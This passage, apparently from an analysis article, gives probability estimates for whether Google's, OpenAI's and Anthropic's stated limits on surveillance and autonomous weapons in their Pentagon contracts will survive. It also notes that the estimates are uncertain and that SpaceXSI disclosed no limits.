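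3. **Google's sentence against both uses, about 60%.** The Pentagon has little reason to delete a sentence that doesn't stop it from doing anything lawful. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Fortune in May that Google's deal lacks even the contractual guarantee on surveillance that OpenAI's seemed to give. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, called it "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Google has deleted a much stronger pledge before, and the public might never learn of a change to a classified contract.
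4. **OpenAI's limit on autonomous weapons, about 55%.** It already permits most of what Pentagon policy permits, so the department has little need to attack it. But the contract clause would probably shrink by itself if the Pentagon relaxed its policy, and OpenAI has tied its own principles to its current understanding of the technology.
5. **Anthropic's ban on fully autonomous weapons, about 45%.** Two more years of progress could remove the main reason for it. The company would probably replace the ban with conditions on testing and supervision, and might describe this as keeping its original position.

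SpaceXSI, the former xAI, has disclosed no limit in its Pentagon contract that could be ranked.

The first-place ranking is the most certain. The last three are so close that one new contract or leaked document could reorder them, and any of the five figures could be wrong by 15 or 20 points. A war or a final court defeat for Anthropic would weaken several of the limits at once. The chance that all five survive is much lower than the figure for any one of them.
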